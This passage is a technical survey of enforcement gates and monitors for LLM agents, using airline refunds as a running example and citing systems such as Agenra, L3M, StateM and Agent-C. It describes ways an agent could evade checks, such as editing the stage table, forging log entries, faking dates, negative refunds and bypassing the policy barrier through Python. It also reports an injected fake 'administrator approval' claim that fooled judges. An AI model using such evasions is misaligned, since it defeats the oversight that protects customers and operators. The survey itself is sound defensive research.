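*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language with a gate written in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. Every effect must match an entry on two lists, one for what the user has authorised and one for what the application permits. Each entry has a quota, which is one unless the application sets another. The gate deducts the use from both lists before it runs the tool, and does not return the use if the tool fails. If the gate instead deducted a refund permission only when the payment provider confirmed the payment, a call that timed out would leave the permission in place, and the agent could send the money again.

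An approval likewise covers one call with exact values, and the gate consumes it before the call. If a supervisor approves a confirmation e-mail and the agent then regenerates the text, the agent needs a new approval even if the wording is identical, because the approval refers to the stored text that the agent first submitted.

Some limits depend on facts the agent learns during the task. Agenra lets the application specify in advance which lookup, and which field of its result, will supply a recipient's address. Nobody can use the permission to send until that lookup succeeds. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra closes the permission for the rest of the task. Limiting the amount of a refund is harder, because the numeric ranges in the published syntax take fixed values. The airline would have to read the fare first and then set the $300 limit itself.

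Never returning a failed use is strict and, as with SoundGate, can leave the customer without a refund until somebody steps in. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more forgiving rule in a runtime for long-lived agents. The runtime reserves the use before the call and restores it only if it can certify that the call never started. If the call may have gone out, the use stays spent and the runtime records the outcome as unknown. This seems the better rule for refunds, since it spares the customer some delays without letting the agent retry a payment that may have gone through.

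### Passing permissions on and taking them back

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, and it must then pass on the permissions for that work too. In Agent libOS, a permission specifies its holder, the resource and the rights, and it can include an expiry time and a number of uses. An agent can pass on the same permission or a narrower one. The support agent could give a payments agent its permission to refund $300 for booking R, or permission for a smaller refund, but not permission to refund another booking. The program that hosts the agents can also set a ceiling for the whole task. Human approval does not make up for a missing permission.

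Narrowing is not enough for single-use permissions. If the support agent gave a copy of its refund permission to each of two helpers, neither copy would exceed the original, but the customer could receive $600. The permission has to move from one agent to the other instead of being copied. In *L3M*, a runtime by researchers at Amazon, a parent agent lends part of its budget of model calls to a child, and the harness refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). A refund permission that agents can delegate needs to be tracked in the same way.

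Restoring a snapshot can also duplicate a permission. If the harness saves the agent's permissions along with its history, a snapshot from before the refund restores the permission and a history that doesn't include the payment. In Agent libOS, a revoked permission stays revoked even if the snapshot contains it. When the runtime starts a copy of an agent from a snapshot, it also drops expired permissions and all those with a limited number of uses. The copy therefore has to request a new permission before it can refund R, and whoever issues that permission can check the payment record first. In Zhang's own tests of the runtime, none of 119 checks found an unauthorised effect and none of another 119 found a wrongful refusal. These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's only author.

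L3M controls authority by kind of effect, such as writing files or contacting the network. Every tool has a footprint, which lists the kinds of effect its code can use. When a session starts, the harness creates a token for each authority in the agent's grant, and the agent receives only the tools whose footprints those tokens cover. Code must present the matching token to produce an effect, and the harness checks the token's scope again. The same check applies to tools that agents write for themselves, so a new tool gives the agent no new authority. Listing kinds of effect is useful for stage tables too, because a table that lists only tool names is out of date as soon as the agent writes another tool.

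Grants in L3M are not tied to a task's progress. A developer could approximate staged permissions by giving each stage to a separate child agent, because the harness deletes a child's grant when it retires the child. Eisenach and colleagues do use stages for software builds. One stage downloads packages from the network without access to the private source code, and the next compiles the source without a network. No later stage regains network access, so permissions only shrink during the build, whereas the airline's refund permission has to be granted late in the task.

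Eisenach and colleagues proved many of L3M's checks in Lean, including the check that a child's grant cannot exceed its parent's when the child starts. They do not claim a proof for the whole runtime. An attacker who takes over an agent can still misuse every permission the agent holds.

### Checking the evidence between stages

Unlike Agenra, Agent libOS and L3M, which also limit what an agent can do, StateM has a list of stages for the airline to fill in. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a file called a runbook, which lists the states of a task, the permitted moves between them and the checks for each move. When the agent asks to move on, StateM confirms that the runbook contains the move and then runs the checks. If one fails, the agent stays in its current state, sees which condition it missed and can try again.

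The checks vary in strength. The host can run a command, such as a query to the booking system, or ask a person to decide. It can also ask another model for a review, or ask the agent to tick off a checklist. Qin and colleagues warn that a ticked checklist shows only what the agent claims to have done. The airline should require a check at least as strong as the query before the agent leaves the cancel stage.

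StateM controls the moves between states and lets the agent use its tools freely within each one. If the agent has a refund tool during the lookup stage, StateM will not stop it from issuing a refund. To prevent that, the airline would also need a gate on the refund tool that reads the current stage from StateM.

Stages do not seem to make capable agents perform worse. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% with StateM, compared with 83.1% in a published run without it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3%, compared with 84.9%, although Qin and colleagues agree that four of its successes should not count, which lowers its score to 94.4%. Much of the gain may come from the advice in the runbook, which they had tuned on this benchmark. On business tasks, with runbooks developed on separate examples, the gain was 0.55 or 1.34 percentage points, depending on how they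 averaged the results.

### Who may change the table

If the agent could edit the stage table, it could move the refund into the lookup stage, and every later check would then pass. Even without bad intentions, it might do this because a customer's message persuaded it, and the goodwill cancellation shows how little persuasion that can take. The records that serve as evidence need the same protection, because an agent that can write "cancelled" into the log that the harness reads could pass the check without editing the table.

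All four systems give the decision to somebody else:

- In Agenra, the application installs the policy before the task begins. The agent may not change it, register values or issue approvals.
- In Agent libOS, the host program writes the ceiling for the task, and the agent can only request permissions.
- In L3M, a human writes the first grant and agents issue grants to their children, but no agent can issue one to itself. The harness refuses a request for too much authority outright and does not trim it to fit.
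- In StateM, the agent may add checks of its own if the runbook permits it. Removing or weakening a check should need a decision by someone with higher privileges.

StateM's exception is reasonable because an extra check can delay the task but cannot release a refund. However, the runbook is an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, and Qin and colleagues leave each deployment to protect it. Agenra has a similar gap. Its barrier between agent and policy does not confine arbitrary Python code, so an agent that can run Python in the same process might get around it.

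### Permission modes in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both write and run software for developers, and both have permission modes. On the developer's own computer, Codex combines two settings. As OpenAI describes them, the sandbox mode limits Codex to reading, lets it edit files inside the project folder, or lets it do anything. The approval policy determines whether Codex asks for approval before every command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. A further option, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, sends eligible requests to a reviewing agent instead of the developer and leaves the sandbox limits unchanged.

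These settings apply to a whole session. Codex keeps its permission to edit files after it has made its last edit, and finishing the tests does not give it any new permissions.

The cloud version of Codex has two stages with different permissions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can use the network and the developer's secrets, such as passwords, to install what the project needs. The platform then removes the secrets before starting the agent, so the agent cannot leak them. The agent works offline by default, but the developer can turn on internet access for the agent phase, which gives up part of the protection.

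Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that users of Claude Code press Shift+Tab to change modes during a session. The usual cycle is manual mode, a mode that approves file edits automatically, and plan mode, which is for working out an approach before making changes. Optional modes include one that skips permission prompts, but rules that forbid a tool apply in every mode. Anthropic also says that the software enforces the rules and that instructions in the prompt do not change what it allows.

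Claude Code's modes are session settings that the user can change at any time. A careful user can treat plan mode as a stage, but the software does not check any evidence from the task before the user moves on. That suits programming, where people go back and forth between editing and testing. The airline knows the order of its steps in advance, so it can require such evidence before the next step begins.

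### Stages that are too narrow and permissions that pile up

A gate blocks correct work when its record is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues inserted about two errors per episode into the gate's record, success fell from 98% to 41%. Rewording the user's requests also lowered success under enforcement, from 100% to 78%, although the harness misidentified the requested step in only about 2% of turns. Agents with just the transcript or the checklist did no worse than before.

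The gate did the most harm when it relied on a model's judgement. PM-Bench tests whether an agent notices when each of its planned tasks is due. In this test, a model judged whether a task was due, and the gate enforced its answer. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate blocked about 22 choices per run, of which about 17 were correct, and the agent's score fell to 0.55, from 0.63 without the gate. The evidence in a stage table should therefore be something that software can look up, such as the status of R, rather than a judgement such as "the customer seems to have agreed".

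Even an accurate table can be too restrictive. Suppose the provider rejects the refund because the customer's card has expired. The agent needs the customer's profile to find another payment method, but its access ended two stages earlier, so a human has to approve an exception. If this happens often, people will start to approve exceptions without reading them.

An example from Shivakumar and colleagues suggests that quotas can be looser for reads than for consequential actions. Their agent looks up an address once and sends one report to it. Raising the lookup quota to two lets the agent recheck the address before sending, while raising the sending quota to two lets it send a second report. In most tasks, extra reads do little harm if the data is not private, but limits on consequential tools are there to prevent extra uses.

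The easiest repair for a stuck agent is to add a permission, and ordinary tests will rarely reveal a problem with it. If the airline adds a second refund permission for R, every legitimate cancellation still works, so a test of the old workflows passes, but the agent can now pay the customer twice. Widening an existing permission can block a legitimate refund as well as allow an extra one. Suppose the list contains one refund for reservation B, followed by one for reservation A, and the gate uses the first entry that fits. If somebody widens the first entry to cover both reservations, a refund for A uses it up and B can no longer get one. The agent could also refund A twice, once under each entry.

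Agenra includes a checker for such changes. On 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept the old workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The checker tests only whether the old workflows remain intact, so the airline needs a separate test for effects it wants to forbid, such as a double refund.

Permissions also accumulate when nobody revokes them. If a user chooses "always allow" to get through one task, the agent still has that permission in the next, when it may be reading a message from a stranger. By contrast, the airline's refund permission ends with its stage, whether or not the agent has used it.

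## Which rules a checkpoint can and cannot enforce

Even with an accurate stage table and a gate that nothing can bypass, an agent can leave a task unfinished. If it cancels reservation R and then stops, the customer has neither a seat nor a refund, and the gate had no call to refuse. No gate can enforce a rule that requires the agent to take a further step. Computer scientists worked out most of the reasons long before anyone built agents.

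### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, an opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into compliance. "No refund before the cancellation" is a safety property because once a trace contains a refund for R with no earlier cancellation, nothing the agent does later can make the trace comply.

Let P be the set of traces that comply with the rule. Every trace is treated as infinitely long, so a run that ends is followed by empty steps. P is a safety property if, for every trace x outside P, there is a number n such that every trace with the same first n steps as x is also outside P.

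A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that complies with it. "Every cancellation is followed by a refund" is a liveness property, not a safety property. However long the customer has waited, the refund might be the next call, so no finite trace proves that the agent has broken the rule.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor evaluates one run at a time and has no information about what the program would do next. If the steps so far are forbidden, it cannot let the run continue on the chance that a later step will repair them. If it stops a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any rule a monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

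Some rules depend on more than one run. Suppose the airline wants the agent's replies to reveal nothing about whether another person has a booking. Whether "I can't help with that" reveals anything depends on what the agent would have said in a different run, where the person had no booking. As Schneider points out, a monitor can't enforce this rule, only a stricter one, such as a ban on looking up other people's bookings.

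Enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one too, but it also stops runs that would not have broken the weaker rule. Safety properties are easy to combine. If an airline puts two monitors in a row, one checking the order of steps and one checking amounts, together they enforce both rules.

### What a gate can enforce

Unlike Schneider's monitor, an agent's gate refuses one call and lets the run continue. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a gate can enforce, and requires it to be sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the effects it lets through never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing when the agent's proposals comply, which rules out a gate that refuses everything.

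Rules often depend on facts, such as whether the customer has flown a segment. Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that the gate gets reliable answers to these questions. A deterministic gate can then enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when three conditions hold:

- at least one trace complies with the rule;
- the rule is a safety property;
- the gate's memory is good enough to tell good prefixes from bad ones.

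Half of the proof shows how a gate can enforce a safety property. The gate records the effects so far, checks whether the proposed call would complete a bad prefix, and refuses the call if it would. This is enough because every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix.

The other half shows that the gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some trace breaks it even though every prefix of that trace could be continued in a way that complies. Suppose the agent proposes this trace one call at a time. Because each call could still be part of a compliant run, transparency requires the gate to allow it. The gate therefore allows the whole trace, which breaks the rule.

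The condition on memory rules out gates that store nothing between calls. A gate that stores a customer's ID can check that a later call concerns the same customer, but it also needs counters to add up payments. Letting the gate replace a call with a different one does not let it enforce more rules, though it can make refusals less disruptive.

Ray presents this theorem as a refinement of older results in a single-author preprint. The proof is short and uses familiar methods, so the theorem seems safe to rely on, but the assumption about reliable answers is more questionable.

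### A daily refund cap

Suppose the airline allows each customer at most $500 in refunds per day. The gate keeps a counter for each customer on each day, starting at zero. It adds the proposed refund to the counter and refuses the call if the sum exceeds $500.

| Proposed refund | Total so far that day | Total if it goes through | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 on Monday | $0 | $300 | Allow |
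| $250 on Monday | $300 | $550 | Refuse |
| $200 on Monday | $300 | $500 | Allow |
| $250 on Tuesday | $0 | $250 | Allow |

The $250 refund on Monday would complete a bad prefix, because no later call could bring the day's total back under the cap. The gate refuses the refund, and the counter stays at $300 because no money went out. If the gate could replace calls, it could reduce the refund to the remaining $200.

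The daily cap depends on the date and amounts the counter receives. Ray requires the date to come from a trusted clock. If the agent supplied the date as an argument, it could enter tomorrow's and get a fresh counter. Ray also requires nonnegative amounts, because a "refund" of minus $200 would lower the total and allow another payment. Even with these precautions, the agent can refund $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Both refunds comply with the daily cap, so an airline that objects needs a different rule.

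### Rules that require an action

The airline also wants a refund to follow every cancellation. The gate must allow or block a cancellation as soon as the agent proposes it. If the gate blocks it, it stops a run in which the agent would have gone on to issue the refund. If the gate allows it and the agent does nothing more, the rule is broken and there is no later action to block. Ray proves the same thing for a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation.

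The gate can enforce several rules that come close to guaranteeing a refund. After a cancellation, it could refuse every call except the refund. Schneider describes a similar rule in which a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except provide the service, but may still stop without providing it. Until the refund has gone out, the gate could also stop the agent from telling the customer that the case is closed. This prevents a false report, but the refund may still never be sent.

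Reversing the order of the two steps turns the requirement into a prohibition. "No cancellation unless the refund has gone out" is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it. But this order brings back the risk of refunding a booking that is never cancelled. The airline has to choose which half-finished state to risk, or assign the missing step to software or staff able to complete it.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows how to enforce some rules that require an action. It uses an edit automaton, a monitor that can withhold a program's actions and insert its own. When the agent proposes the cancellation, the monitor holds it back but lets the agent continue as if it had gone through. If the agent later proposes the refund, the monitor releases both in order. If the agent never proposes the refund, the monitor never releases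 the cancellation, and the customer keeps the seat.

An edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite trace complies with such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. Database transactions are a typical example, because the trace complies again each time a transaction finishes. Renewal properties include every safety property and some others, so an edit automaton can enforce more than a gate that only refuses.

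For agents, however, the pretence often fails. The stage table opens the refund stage only when the booking system lists R as cancelled, so if a monitor is holding the cancellation back, the agent never gets to propose the refund. Ligatti and colleagues give e-mail as an example of an action that a monitor cannot fake, because the program may need the recipient's reply before it continues. Their earlier report, *Edit Automata* (2003), shows that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if each action has to go through before the program takes its next step and the program may act in any order.

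Overlapping tasks can also stall a monitor. Suppose an agent tries to cancel booking 1, cancel booking 2, refund 1, cancel 3, refund 2, and so on without end. Every cancellation is eventually followed by a refund, but at least one refund is always outstanding, so a monitor that waits until none is outstanding would hold everything back forever. If the order between bookings does not matter, the monitor could treat each booking separately and release its cancellation and refund together as soon as it has both.

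### What a deadline adds

Suppose the airline requires the refund within ten minutes of the cancellation. The rule is now a safety property, because ten minutes without a refund form a bad prefix. The gate still cannot enforce it, because the end of the tenth minute completes the bad prefix and the gate cannot stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar rule, a maximum waiting time in seconds, to show that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. Ray's theorem assumes that every event in the trace is a proposal the gate can refuse, so it does not apply to clock ticks.

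The gate can enforce the rule if the airline counts calls instead of minutes. If the refund must be among the next five calls, the gate allows up to four other calls and then refuses anything except the refund. However, an agent that stops making calls before issuing the refund never reaches the limit, and the customer doesn't get the money.

Many rules that mention time don't have this problem. To enforce the airline's 24-hour limit, the gate only has to check the clock when the agent proposes a cancellation, and refuse if it is too late and no other ground applies. This works because the limit forbids an action after a certain time, instead of requiring one before a certain time as the refund deadline does.

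A deadline for the refund is still useful because it defines when a missing refund becomes a violation. The software can then raise an alarm after ten minutes so that something other than the gate can deal with the refund.

### When the gate relies on a fallible judge

The booking system records when the customer booked, but not whether travel insurance covers "a family emergency". For questions like this, the airline might have a model score the action from 0 to 100 and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold. The gate can then let a bad action through (a miss) or stop a legitimate one (a false block). Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks.

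For any given miss rate, the gate's information limits how low its false-block rate can go. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, to show how to reach that limit. For each piece of evidence, the airline works out how many times as common it is among bad actions as among legitimate ones. It then blocks the actions with the highest ratios first, until the miss rate is low enough. If a score of 90 is 50 times as common among bad refunds as among legitimate ones, and a score of 60 is only twice as common, the gate should block refunds that score 90 first.

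No wrapper can do better with the same information, but a judge that also sees the customer's payment history might, because the history is new information. Ray adds that extra context cannot make the best possible rule worse. A particular model with a particular prompt, however, may get worse when it has more to read.

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each miss 5% of bad refunds and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones, and the gate blocks any refund that either judge flags. The gate will miss between 0% and 5% of bad refunds and block between 10% and 20% of legitimate ones, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap.

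Even a good judge can block more legitimate actions than bad ones when bad ones are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposed refunds are bad, and the judge misses 5% of the bad refunds and blocks 10% of the legitimate ones. It would then block 95 bad refunds and 990 legitimate ones.

| | Bad refunds | Legitimate refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Let through | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
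| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 9% of the blocked refunds are bad, so a supervisor who reviews them sees more than ten legitimate requests for every bad one. To make half of the blocks correct without missing more bad refunds, the airline would need a false-block rate just under 1%. This is hard to see from a summary score such as AUC, which measures how well a judge ranks bad actions above legitimate ones over all thresholds. Two judges with the same AUC can differ a lot at the threshold the airline uses.

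Misses also add up over a task. If the judge checks 20 actions, each independently has a 1% chance of being bad, and the judge misses 5% of bad actions, the chance that at least one bad action gets through is about 1%. If an attacker makes all 20 actions bad, that chance rises to 64%. The 1% figure depends on bad actions staying rare, which the airline does not control.

### What a calibration certificate promises

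The airline has to choose a threshold without knowing the judge's true error rates. Ray uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from known examples of bad actions. Let δ be the share of tasks in which the airline will tolerate a bad action, and H the number of judged actions per task.

1. Collect n bad actions and have the judge score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
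3. Calculate (n + 1) × δ/H and round down.
4. Use the score at that position as the threshold. If the result is zero, block everything.

Suppose the airline has 99 bad refunds from past cases, judges one refund per task and tolerates a 5% chance of error. Since 100 × 0.05 = 5, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. If the next bad refund comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that its score falls below the threshold is at most 5%.

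The certificate guarantees that, on average, a bad action gets through in at most a fraction δ of tasks. This average is taken over both future tasks and the sets of examples the airline might have collected. An unlucky set can therefore produce a threshold that lets bad actions through in more than δ of tasks, even though the certificate still holds. The guarantee also requires that future bad actions resemble the examples.

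The certificate doesn't limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it. The gate will block everything if the airline has too few examples. With a target of 5%, the airline needs at least 19 examples for one judged action and 139 for seven. With a target of 1% and 20 judged actions, it needs at least 1,999. The airline can avoid dividing the target by H, the number of judged actions, if it calibrates on whole tasks, but it then needs examples of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

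Ray tried the method on 23 judges, using 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The judges saw only the text of each instruction. With half of the attackers' goals available for calibration, a target of 5% made all 23 judges block everything. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. The test was small and the judges had little context, so the results are stronger evidence of the need for examples than of how well a judge could do in practice.

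The certificate may also be stricter than the airline wants when bad actions are rare, because the calculation allows for every judged action being bad. If only 1% of refunds are bad, a judge that misses 5% of the bad ones lets one through in about 0.05% of single-refund tasks. The airline could accept more misses in order to block fewer legitimate refunds, but it would then be relying on bad refunds staying rare.

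An attacker can break the guarantee by changing what the judge reads. Ray edited all 35 attackers' goals to include a short claim that an administrator had already given approval, and kept the threshold at 50 out of 100. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma's went from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive.

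If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, Ray's bound on unsafe tasks grows from δ to δ + Hη. The airline can compensate with a stricter target, but only if it has proved a limit on η smaller than δ/H. Testing a few phrases can't prove such a limit, because an untested phrase might do more damage, and Ray lists a practical method for proving one as an open problem. These phrases don't affect the refund cap, because the counter reads only the customer, the date and the amount.

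### When refusals change what the agent does

A simple way to estimate a gate's performance is to record runs without it, have the judge score the actions, and count how many the gate would have blocked. This estimate leaves out how the agent reacts to refusals once the gate is on. After the gate refuses a refund, one model might hand the case to a human, while another might offer the customer a voucher of the same value. The two models may look identical in the recorded runs because nothing was refused.

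Ray proves that no method can always recover the missing information from such recordings and the judge's scores. For example, suppose 10% of first requests are bad, the judge gives every request the same score, and the airline tolerates no bad payments. The gate has to refuse every first request, which blocks an average of 0.9 legitimate requests per task. If the agent's follow-up requests are all legitimate, the gate can allow them and the average stays at 0.9. If half of them are bad, the gate has to refuse them all, and the average rises to 1.4. Recordings made without a gate are the same in both cases.

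The best threshold changes as well. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is bad, λ the cost of letting a bad action through, and w the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Let Γ be the extra cost that the airline can expect later in the task if it blocks the action now. In Ray's model, the gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Suppose approving a bad refund does 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If blocking has no later consequences, the gate should block when the probability that the refund is bad is 5% or higher. If each block also causes later harm equal to that of blocking one good refund, the threshold rises to 10%.

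A gate can block fewer legitimate proposals, under the same limit on unsafe runs, if it uses its record of what it has already blocked. Ray constructed a two-step model in which the second proposal always gets the same score. That proposal is bad 60% of the time if the gate blocked a high-scoring first action, but only 2% of the time if it blocked a low-scoring one. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, the best gate that used the whole history blocked 0.55 legitimate proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and step and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold. These numbers come from an invented example, but in Ray's live reruns, too, some attacks succeeded only when the gate was on.

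The refund cap still holds whatever the agent proposes. An agent that reacts badly to refusals can waste time or leave the customer without help, but the counter stops it from refunding more than $500 a day.

### Checking whether a rule can ever apply

Before the airline relies on a rule, it should check that the rule can block something. For example, a cap of $500 per task never takes effect if another rule already limits each task to one refund of $300. Ray shows that no program can make this check for every rule if the rules may use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a program that could check every rule could also determine whether any program will ever finish. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that this is impossible.

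It is impossible to predict what these rules will do over all possible runs, but the gate can still enforce them because it only has to evaluate one proposed call at each step.

Ray identifies a more limited kind of rule that a program can always check, although the check may take very long in the worst case. In these rules, counters can only go up and can be compared only with fixed numbers. If each customer has a separate counter, the rule must treat every customer independently. Such rules are enough for daily caps, rate limits, requiring a login before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission.

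The airline can easily write a rule that falls outside this group by accident. If it subtracts later charges from a customer's refund total, the counter can go down. If it requires that the agent never issue more refunds than cancellations, the rule compares two counters. The airline can often rewrite such a rule. For example, "at most one refund per reservation, and only after its cancellation" needs just a short record for each reservation, and a program can check it. This rule also prevents the agent from refunding one customer twice and another not at all, which the comparison of totals would allow.

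## Writing the rules and checking plans against them

A gate needs rules that a program can evaluate, but an airline writes its policy in prose, so somebody has to translate it. Researchers have designed several languages for this, which differ in what they can express and in how easily mistakes go unnoticed. With Soteria, the airline can also check an agent's plan against the rules before the agent calls any tool.

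### One rule in four notations

Suppose a rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after a check confirms that the customer has taken none of the flights on it. The agent has a tool for this check, which takes a reservation number and returns true or false. The four versions of the rule below adapt each language's published syntax to that tool.

In AgentSpec, the language of Wang and colleagues, the rule has a trigger, a condition and a response:

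```
rule @cancel_only_unflown
trigger cancel_reservation
check !confirmed_unflown
enforce stop
end
```

The word after `trigger` names the event that activates the rule, here a proposed cancellation. The word after `check` is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the agent proposes a cancellation and nothing has confirmed that the reservation is unflown, AgentSpec carries out the response after `enforce`, which stops the action.

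The rule is short because most of its logic is in `confirmed_unflown`, a function that the developer writes in ordinary code. The function has to search the trace for a check of this reservation that returned true. If the developer forgets to compare the reservation numbers, the five lines above won't show the mistake. But AgentSpec does offer a choice of responses, since it can stop the action, ask the user, have the model re-examine the situation, or run a different action, which could be the missing check. Triggers can also be events outside the agent's tool calls, such as rain or a red light in the rules for self-driving cars.

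*AgentLTL* uses a form of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

∀r ∈ R: (¬cancel(r) U unflown(r)) ∨ G ¬cancel(r)

R is the set of reservation numbers in the trace, and ∀r ∈ R means "for every reservation r in R". cancel(r) is true at a step where the agent cancels r, and unflown(r) is true at a step where the check of r returns true. ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and G means "at every step". p U q, read "p until q", is true if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

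The formula therefore requires that, for each reservation, the agent either does not cancel it until the check has returned true, or never cancels it. The second option is needed because U is satisfied only if the check eventually succeeds. Without it, an agent that only answered a question about a reservation would break the rule by never running the check.

Temporal operators can also be nested. If the airline wants a new check whenever the agent has changed the flights, it can add:

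∀r ∈ R: G (change(r) → ((¬cancel(r) U unflown(r)) ∨ G ¬cancel(r)))

The arrow means "if, then". After any change to r, an earlier check no longer counts.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has ready-made templates for such rules:

```
before(
  cancel_reservation(id = r1), True,
  k: check_no_flown(id = r2),
  r1 == r2 && output(k) == "true"
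)
```

The rule restricts the first call, and `True` means that the rule applies to every such call. The second call, labelled k, must have come earlier. The last line requires that both calls concern the same reservation and that the output of k was true (`==` means "equals" and `&&` means "and").

Agent-C can also query a tool's current state. If the airline's developers supply a read-only function for this, the last line can include `state(no_segment_flown(r1)) == true`, and Agent-C then queries the booking system just before the cancellation. The version that only reads the trace relies on an earlier check, so it still allows the cancellation if the customer's first flight has departed since.

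He and colleagues write Soteria's rules directly in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is". With slightly simplified names, theirs is:

∀c: Cancel. ∃k: NoFlown. k ≺ c ∧ k.rid = c.rid ∧ k.result = true

Every cancellation call c must come after a flown-flight check k (k ≺ c) that had the same reservation number (k.rid = c.rid) and returned true. The symbol ∧ means "and". If the agent has checked only booking 1 and proposes to cancel booking 2, no k in the trace has booking 2's number, so the call breaks the rule.

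On this rule, Soteria and Agent-C agree. Soteria adds a symbol for the origin of a value, ⇝, which He and colleagues use in a rule about refunds:

∀p: Refund. ∃g: GetReservation. g.result ⇝ p.amount ∧ g.rid = p.rid

The amount p.amount must depend on data from an earlier lookup g of the same reservation. Requiring it to equal a value in the record would be too strict, because if the airline deducts a $50 fee from a $350 fare, the result is $300, which isn't in the record. But dependence alone would also allow an amount of twice the fare, so the airline still needs a rule for calculating the amount.

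| Notation | Where the link between check and cancellation is written | Built-in feature that the other three lack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | In the developer's own function | Triggers outside the agent's tool calls |
| AgentLTL | In a temporal formula | A graded score for a whole run, which can also serve to train a model |
| Agent-C | In a template for two calls | Queries to a tool's present state, made while the model is writing the call |
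| Soteria | In a formula of first-order logic | Tracking of where an argument came from |

The table lists only built-in features. AgentSpec and AgentLTL also accept functions written by the developer. These can do almost anything, but whether the rule is correct then depends on code that the notation does not show.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

The other systems wait for a finished tool call, but Agent-C intervenes while the model is producing one. Suppose the model starts to cancel reservation R without having run the check:

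1. The model writes the tool's name and its arguments. Agent-C confirms that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C fetches any state that the rules mention.
3. It adds the draft call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
4. It asks Z3, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules.
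5. No continuation can insert a check before a cancellation that is already in the trace, so the answer is no. Agent-C discards the draft, and the model writes another call.

If a company runs the model on its own machines, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the model's output and continue from there. It also lowers the probability of the rejected text so that the model does not repeat it. Commercial providers do not give outsiders this access, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

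The fourth step also applies to rules that require a later action. The airline can use Agent-C's `after` template to require a refund after every cancellation. This rule does not block the cancellation, since a refund could still follow. Agent-C checks the rule when the model tries to end the run and reports an error if the refund is missing but, like any gate, it cannot make the agent issue one.

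### Turning a plan into something a program can check

A gate that checks one call at a time can refuse a step only after the agent has taken the earlier ones. By then the agent may have changed something that makes the task impossible to finish. He and colleagues therefore have the model write a plan first. Soteria checks the plan before the agent calls any tool and returns an explanation of any fault it finds.

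The plan is a set of states connected by transitions. A state is a point in the procedure. A transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and then moves to another state. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition that the data collected so far must meet before the agent may take that transition. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely continue. Plans may not contain loops.

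This resembles the airline's stage table, which people write in advance, but here the model writes a new plan for each request, so the plan needs checking.

Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition that must be true of the arguments and a postcondition that will be true of the result. For a refund tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition that the result includes a reference number. A contract covers only one call, not the rest of the trace, so the airline has to write the flown-flight rule separately.

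Soteria then works out what must be true at each state, whatever the tools return. It starts with the plan's inputs. After a tool call it adds the tool's postcondition, and after a guard it adds the guard. If two branches lead to the same state, it records that one set of facts or the other holds. Call the result Σ(s) for state s. Soteria uses it for three checks:

- Tool contracts: wherever the plan calls a tool, the known facts and the guard must imply the tool's precondition. In symbols, Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P, where g is the guard, P is the precondition and ⇒ means "implies".
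- Dead ends: at every state before the end, at least one transition must be open. If the guards there are g₁ to gₙ, this requires Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ). Σ(s) must also be possible, since otherwise no run could ever reach the state.
- Policy compliance: every path through the plan must satisfy every policy rule.

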